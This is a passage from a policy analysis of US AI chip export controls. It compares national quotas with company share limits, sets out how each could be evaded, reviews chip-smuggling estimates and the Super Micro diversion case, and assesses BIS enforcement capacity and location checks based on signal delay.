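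Leaving a data centre's chips idle for a month can cost a company more than paying higher electricity prices for a year. A 100-megawatt data centre with the Indiana campus's ratio of computing to power could hold about 25,000 GB300s, worth almost $1.9 billion. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about $31 million every month. If foreign electricity were 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper, building abroad would save about $26 million a year. A company that foresaw a month's delay could postpone buying the chips, but it would lose a month of revenue.

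Anthropic drew the opposite policy conclusion from the same shortages. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build at full speed both in the United States and abroad, and that foreign subsidies and energy would draw the data centres away. It expected that without controls the United States could become a net consumer of foreign computing power within three to five years. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) compares this to the loss of solar panel and battery manufacturing.

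So far, the American share of capacity has risen instead, although no quota or share limit was in force. Licensing delays and the war with Iran have slowed construction in the Gulf, so the rise does not clearly show what companies would otherwise choose. Anthropic's three-to-five-year period has also not ended.

Microsoft and Anthropic also disagree about how foreign data centres affect American industry. Microsoft cited its $700 million expansion in Poland, which would use electrical generators from Indiana, as an example of how such projects lead to American exports. By Anthropic's reasoning, while generators are scarce, each one shipped to Poland is one fewer for an American site. Microsoft's argument becomes stronger once manufacturers can expand production, because foreign orders then pay for more factories.

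### When a host country requires local computing

Some countries require companies to keep certain data within their borders. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store data on Indian payments only in India. They may process a payment abroad but must delete the foreign copy within a day. A bank that wanted to train a fraud detection model on ten years of payment records would therefore in practice need chips in India, even though the rule does not dictate where every AI chip must be.

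Suppose an American cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents had reached its 7% limit in India, and Indian banks asked for another 10,000 there. To supply them, the company would first have had to add about 133,000 outside India. It could have obeyed both governments by turning the banks away, but it would have lost their business. The banks would have had to find another supplier, perhaps an Indian company with national status or another American company still below its 7% limit.

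Glueck asked how the rule would treat "sovereign clouds", which companies run within a country under its government's requirements, and cloud equipment in banks' own buildings. The answer depended on who owned the chips. Machines that Oracle owned in a Mumbai bank's server room would count toward Oracle's 7%, while machines the bank bought would count toward India's quota unless the bank stayed within the small-order limit. That limit would be enough for one bank's fraud detection, but a national cloud for many banks and ministries would soon exceed it.

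Glueck points out that the security standard, FedRAMP High, requires data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction. Read literally, this control would have prevented any foreign data centre from qualifying for universal status. BIS is unlikely to have intended that, since the status existed so that companies could build abroad, but it would have had to waive or reinterpret the control.

American cloud companies can now put as many chips in India as their customers there need, because no share limit is in force. The majority test in the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict them much less than the 7% limit, because it applies to a company's total foreign capacity.

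## Counting chips and catching violations

To enforce India's quota, BIS would have needed to know how many chips it had licensed for India and whether they stayed there. To enforce an American company's 7% limit in India, it would also have needed to know how many chips the company owned in Ohio and Texas, where nobody needs an export licence to install them. BIS wrote reporting duties for both limits into the Diffusion Rule but never used them. Prosecutors have since described how smugglers deceived inspectors who were checking similar records.

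### What BIS would need to know

BIS could get most of the numbers it needed for a quota by adding up its own licences, because each application for a capped country had to cover that country alone and give the order's total TPP. The totals could become wrong after delivery. If a buyer in Brunei secretly sold 5,000 H100s to a company in Malaysia, BIS would still count them towards Brunei's total instead of Malaysia's. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on checking who has a chip after its sale, but don't themselves provide a way to do it.

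To enforce a share limit, BIS needs to know a company's worldwide inventory, and it would have to take the domestic part largely on trust. A company that overstated its American stock by 100,000 H100-equivalents could put about 33,000 more outside the partner countries. An inspector could check the claim against electricity use, since that many chips would need about 160 megawatts at the Indiana campus's ratio of power to chips. But Ansari considers power readings reliable only for coarse estimates, and they would miss chips stored in a warehouse, which the rule apparently counted in full.

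Outsiders can at least check a country's total against customs records, as Epoch AI does, but they can't check a company's share that way.

### The Diffusion Rule's reports and notices

BIS set up a public "Country Allocation Dashboard" to list each country's allocation and the TPP licensed so far. It last updated the page on 15 January 2025, the day it published the rule in the Federal Register. Regular updates would have helped buyers plan, but their competitors could also have seen when an allocation was running out and rushed to buy first.

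Validated companies would have had to report much more. According to AGORA's copy of the regulation, each company had to report its chips at each facility to BIS every 1 February and 1 August. The report had to cover parents and subsidiaries, and include chips not yet installed and those lost, broken, moved or resold. Every 15 January and 15 July, the company also had to file an inventory of the chips it had received under its validated status. Firms that reexported chips to it had to file their own half-yearly reports, so BIS could compare them with the company's.

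Read literally, the list of installed chips in the February and August accounts covers facilities in partner countries but not in the middle-group countries, where BIS had more reason to look. This was probably a drafting mistake. The next item is a breakdown of computing power in all permitted countries, so BIS would still have received figures for Malaysia or India.

A universal validated end user also had to give advance notice of its plans:

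- 180 days before the first shipment to a new data centre, including the site's address.
- 60 days before moving chips between countries under its universal status, or before building in a country it had not already named to BIS.

BIS could respond to the 60-day notice by requiring a licence or adding conditions for that country. The 180-day notice would have slowed even uncontroversial projects. A company that found an empty building with a power connection in Brazil in January could not have sent chips there until July.

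Validated companies had to keep records for five years, report their own breaches, and let BIS inspect their sites. If they failed to comply, BIS could revoke their status.

BIS would have known less about ordinary buyers in partner countries. Each buyer signed a single certificate promising not to pass chips to companies from other countries without permission. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). With the usual eight chips per server, all 130 would total about 62 million TPP, so a Taiwanese buyer could have ordered about four times as many before the seller had to send BIS the certificate.

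### Between 1 February and 1 August

BIS would have checked American companies against the 50% limit only on the two filing dates. Suppose the American company with 2 million H100-equivalents has exactly half of them abroad on 1 February, then installs another 300,000 in Germany in March. Its foreign share rises to 57%. If it adds 300,000 in the United States by the end of July, its share is back to 50% on 1 August and it passes both checks.

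It might not need to build anything at home. On 31 July it could sell the 300,000 German chips to a German bank, rent them back, and then buy them back on 2 August. On the measurement date it would own a million chips in the United States and a million abroad, without having moved any. Banks have used similar temporary sales to make their balance sheets look smaller at the end of a quarter. BIS would probably have noticed, because the chip account had to include resales, but the 50% limit does not explicitly ban the practice. An average of month-end figures would have been harder to manipulate.

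Exceeding 50% for a few months would do little harm to the aim of keeping most capacity at home, especially if the extra chips were in an allied country. BIS would still have depended on notices and half-yearly accounts to learn of breaches of the 25% and 7% limits, which have no measurement date. A national quota has no measurement date to plan around, because each licence adds to a total that does not fall before the end of 2027.

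### Ways around each rule

| Method | National quota | Firm-level share limit |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting orders among shell buyers | Strong incentive, because small orders don't count | Little use to a company that can already import freely |
| Reselling chips across a border | Strong incentive once a neighbouring country is full | Possible, but the company risks its approval everywhere |
| Rearranging ownership | Mainly useful for disguising who the buyer is | Strong incentive, because only owned chips count |
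| Overstating chips at home | No effect | Raises the permitted amount abroad |
| Timing purchases around a reporting date | No effect | Works for the 50% limit |

Small orders would have been the easiest way around the quota, but the limit of 1,700 H100s a year covered a whole corporate group, so a smuggler would have needed shell companies that appeared to have different owners. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 is about 390 times that limit. Spread over two years and 150 countries, that volume would have required an average of fewer than two shell buyers per country each year.

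A Florida prosecution suggests how little of a track record a shell company needs to buy AI chips. Prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a company that had completed no property deals, acted as the buyer of processors bound for China, EconoTimes reports. Epoch AI's record of the case lists 400 A100s, equal to about 126 H100s. A foreign shell company could have bought 13 times that amount in one year without exceeding the small-order limit.

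Share limits encourage companies to change who owns the chips. An American cloud company could take a 49% stake in a Malaysian data centre company and rent its chips. If the Malaysian company did not count as a subsidiary, its chips would not count towards the American company's 7% limit. The Malaysian company would still need its own approval or part of Malaysia's quota.

A company might also have used a sister company, another subsidiary of the same parent, to avoid the share limits. The limits mention only subsidiaries and parents, whereas the regulation's exception for chip manufacturing also mentions "other subsidiaries of the same parent". A group could have argued that a sister company's chips in Malaysia did not count, and BIS could have answered that the parent owned them indirectly.

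Firms may also get around rules based on headquarters by buying chips through a US-based company. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale to a company in California is not an export, so BIS may not have a chance to review the chips until they leave the country, and then only if the company applies for a licence.

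### Estimates of smuggling

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulates two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities directly from server makers or chipmakers, and reexport some of them. CNAS based its assumptions on news reports where it could. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, though sellers' claims about their stock are unreliable.

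Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the compute smuggled into China in two ways. The first adds up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations, shipments that never reached China and undetected smuggling raises this to about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and allows for deals that bypass them, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000.

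The most important assumption is that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The Chinese sales estimate also uses CNAS's assumptions about how many sellers there are and how much they sell, so the two organisations' similar results for 2024, about 136,000 and 169,000 chips, don't independently confirm each other.

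Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It doesn't prove smuggling on its own, because customs agencies can classify the same goods differently or disagree about where they came from.

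Nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations comes from two cases. One is Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as possible smuggling and allows for the chance that none reached China.

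The other case involves a South-East Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Epoch AI converts the purchases to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times a middle-group country's three-year quota. If the buyer had no validated status, the quota would have blocked most of those purchases or forced the smugglers to set up fronts in at least three countries. Quotas would therefore have complicated large-scale smuggling, but they could not have stopped a well-organised network.

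### The Super Micro case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release, describes the alleged scheme. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker, are accused of directing the South-East Asian company to order servers as if for itself. A shipping company then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

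Prosecutors say the conspirators put thousands of non-working replica servers in rented warehouses to fool inspectors. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors allege that the real ones had already left for China. The day before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a camera filmed Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant and answered the inspectors' questions.

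Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. The court is scheduled to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleged that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used companies he owned to hide who was ordering the servers, and one of the companies involved develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Oreskovic (2026) notes in *DOJ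 charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

The new charges also complicate the estimates. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro buyer as separate cases because they appeared to be different companies with different suppliers. If both cases involve some of the same servers, Epoch AI's list of allegations counts those servers twice.

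In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on suspicion of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS's enforcement unit has 299 positions, a $122 million budget for fiscal 2026 and 25 officials stationed abroad (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). That is one official abroad for every six middle-group countries, and these officials cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Kessler told Congress that his investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle. He asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad for fiscal 2027.

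BIS as a whole requested $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, but that bill is not yet law. BIS would still have to decide how to use any added money. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs.

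The two instruments would require different work from these people. If 30 companies in each middle-group country used the small-order exception, BIS would receive certificates for some 4,500 buyers a year, many of which it would not know. Share limits might apply to about a dozen large companies with better records, but each could have hundreds of sites. BIS would do much of the checking in the United States, where it would not need a foreign government to admit its inspectors.

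### Location checks by signal delay

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Each millisecond allows at most 150 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of light speed and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is usually much closer than that.

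Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's owner claims the chip is in Johor, just across the border. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | The chip is not in China, but may be in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia |
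| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | The chip is not in China |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | Very little, since most of China is within range |

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is in China, because a busy network or a slow computer can also cause delay. The owner could repeat the test until one reply is fast enough. A smuggler can't make a reply arrive sooner than light allows. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracts a chip's private key could fake its location. A device in Singapore holding the copied key could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart suggest physical inspections and security cameras as an alternative that needs no new technology.

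The method is much better at detecting diversion to China than at enforcing a quota. Johor Bahru is only about 25 kilometres from central Singapore, a round trip of less than 0.2 milliseconds at light speed, so ordinary network delays could hide whether a chip is in Malaysia or Singapore. The method can easily distinguish Virginia from Germany, which would help enforce a 50% limit, but only if it also covered the company's domestic chips. It can't identify a chip's owner or the customer using it remotely, and chips in storage don't reply.

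The Diffusion Rule made limited use of this idea. Companies applying for national status had to explain how they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, and BIS gave measuring reply times to nearby secure servers as an example. BIS did not require this of companies applying for universal status, although the 7% limit also depended on which country their chips were in.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in from signal delay. Installation would be optional, so a smuggler could decline it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check on advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill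 Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

The bill may not lead to signal checks. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections and companies' own declarations. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a method. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the text mentions "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones. The Super Micro case supports that objection, because the conspirators allegedly used their advance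 notice to prepare the fake servers. An inspector would have learned more by asking them to switch the machines on, or to have the machines sign a random number, than by counting boxes.

By 8 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was in the same House defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The committee version covers chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would help BIS find smuggled chips but would not verify the American half of a company's inventory.

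### Punishing a company or a country

A company with universal status has a lot to lose from a violation. If BIS revoked that status over a diversion in Malaysia, the company would need licences for new chips in India and Brazil too, and would compete there for whatever remained of the quotas. A shell company set up for one order loses almost nothing when BIS bans it, because its owners can register another.

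Revocation would be too severe for many breaches of the share limits. If an American company had 51% of its capacity abroad on 1 August because a power line in Ohio was late, BIS would be unlikely to stop it from expanding worldwide, which would also hurt the company's customers. The conditions for validated companies mention no smaller penalty for missing a share, such as a temporary freeze on new foreign sites. BIS can fine companies for export violations, and its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. A fixed charge for each excess chip would have been easier to apply than revocation, which BIS might be reluctant to carry out.

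A national quota has no comparable penalty for the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can prosecute a smuggler or put it on the Entity List, but if it stopped licensing chips for Malaysia, it would also punish hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong. The Diffusion Rule had one country-level penalty. If either government withdrew from an arrangement between the two governments, BIS could revoke the status of every national validated end user that depended on it. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can also impose temporary export bans on foreign people and companies involved in evasion, alongside measures against governments that tolerate it.

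Under a quota, smuggling would hurt honest buyers even without a penalty. Chips licensed for Malaysia would still count against its total after smugglers had taken them to China, leaving fewer for local companies. This would give the Malaysian government its own reason to investigate suspicious buyers. Share limits would give it much less reason, because chips stolen from an American company's data centre would not reduce what Malaysian companies could buy.
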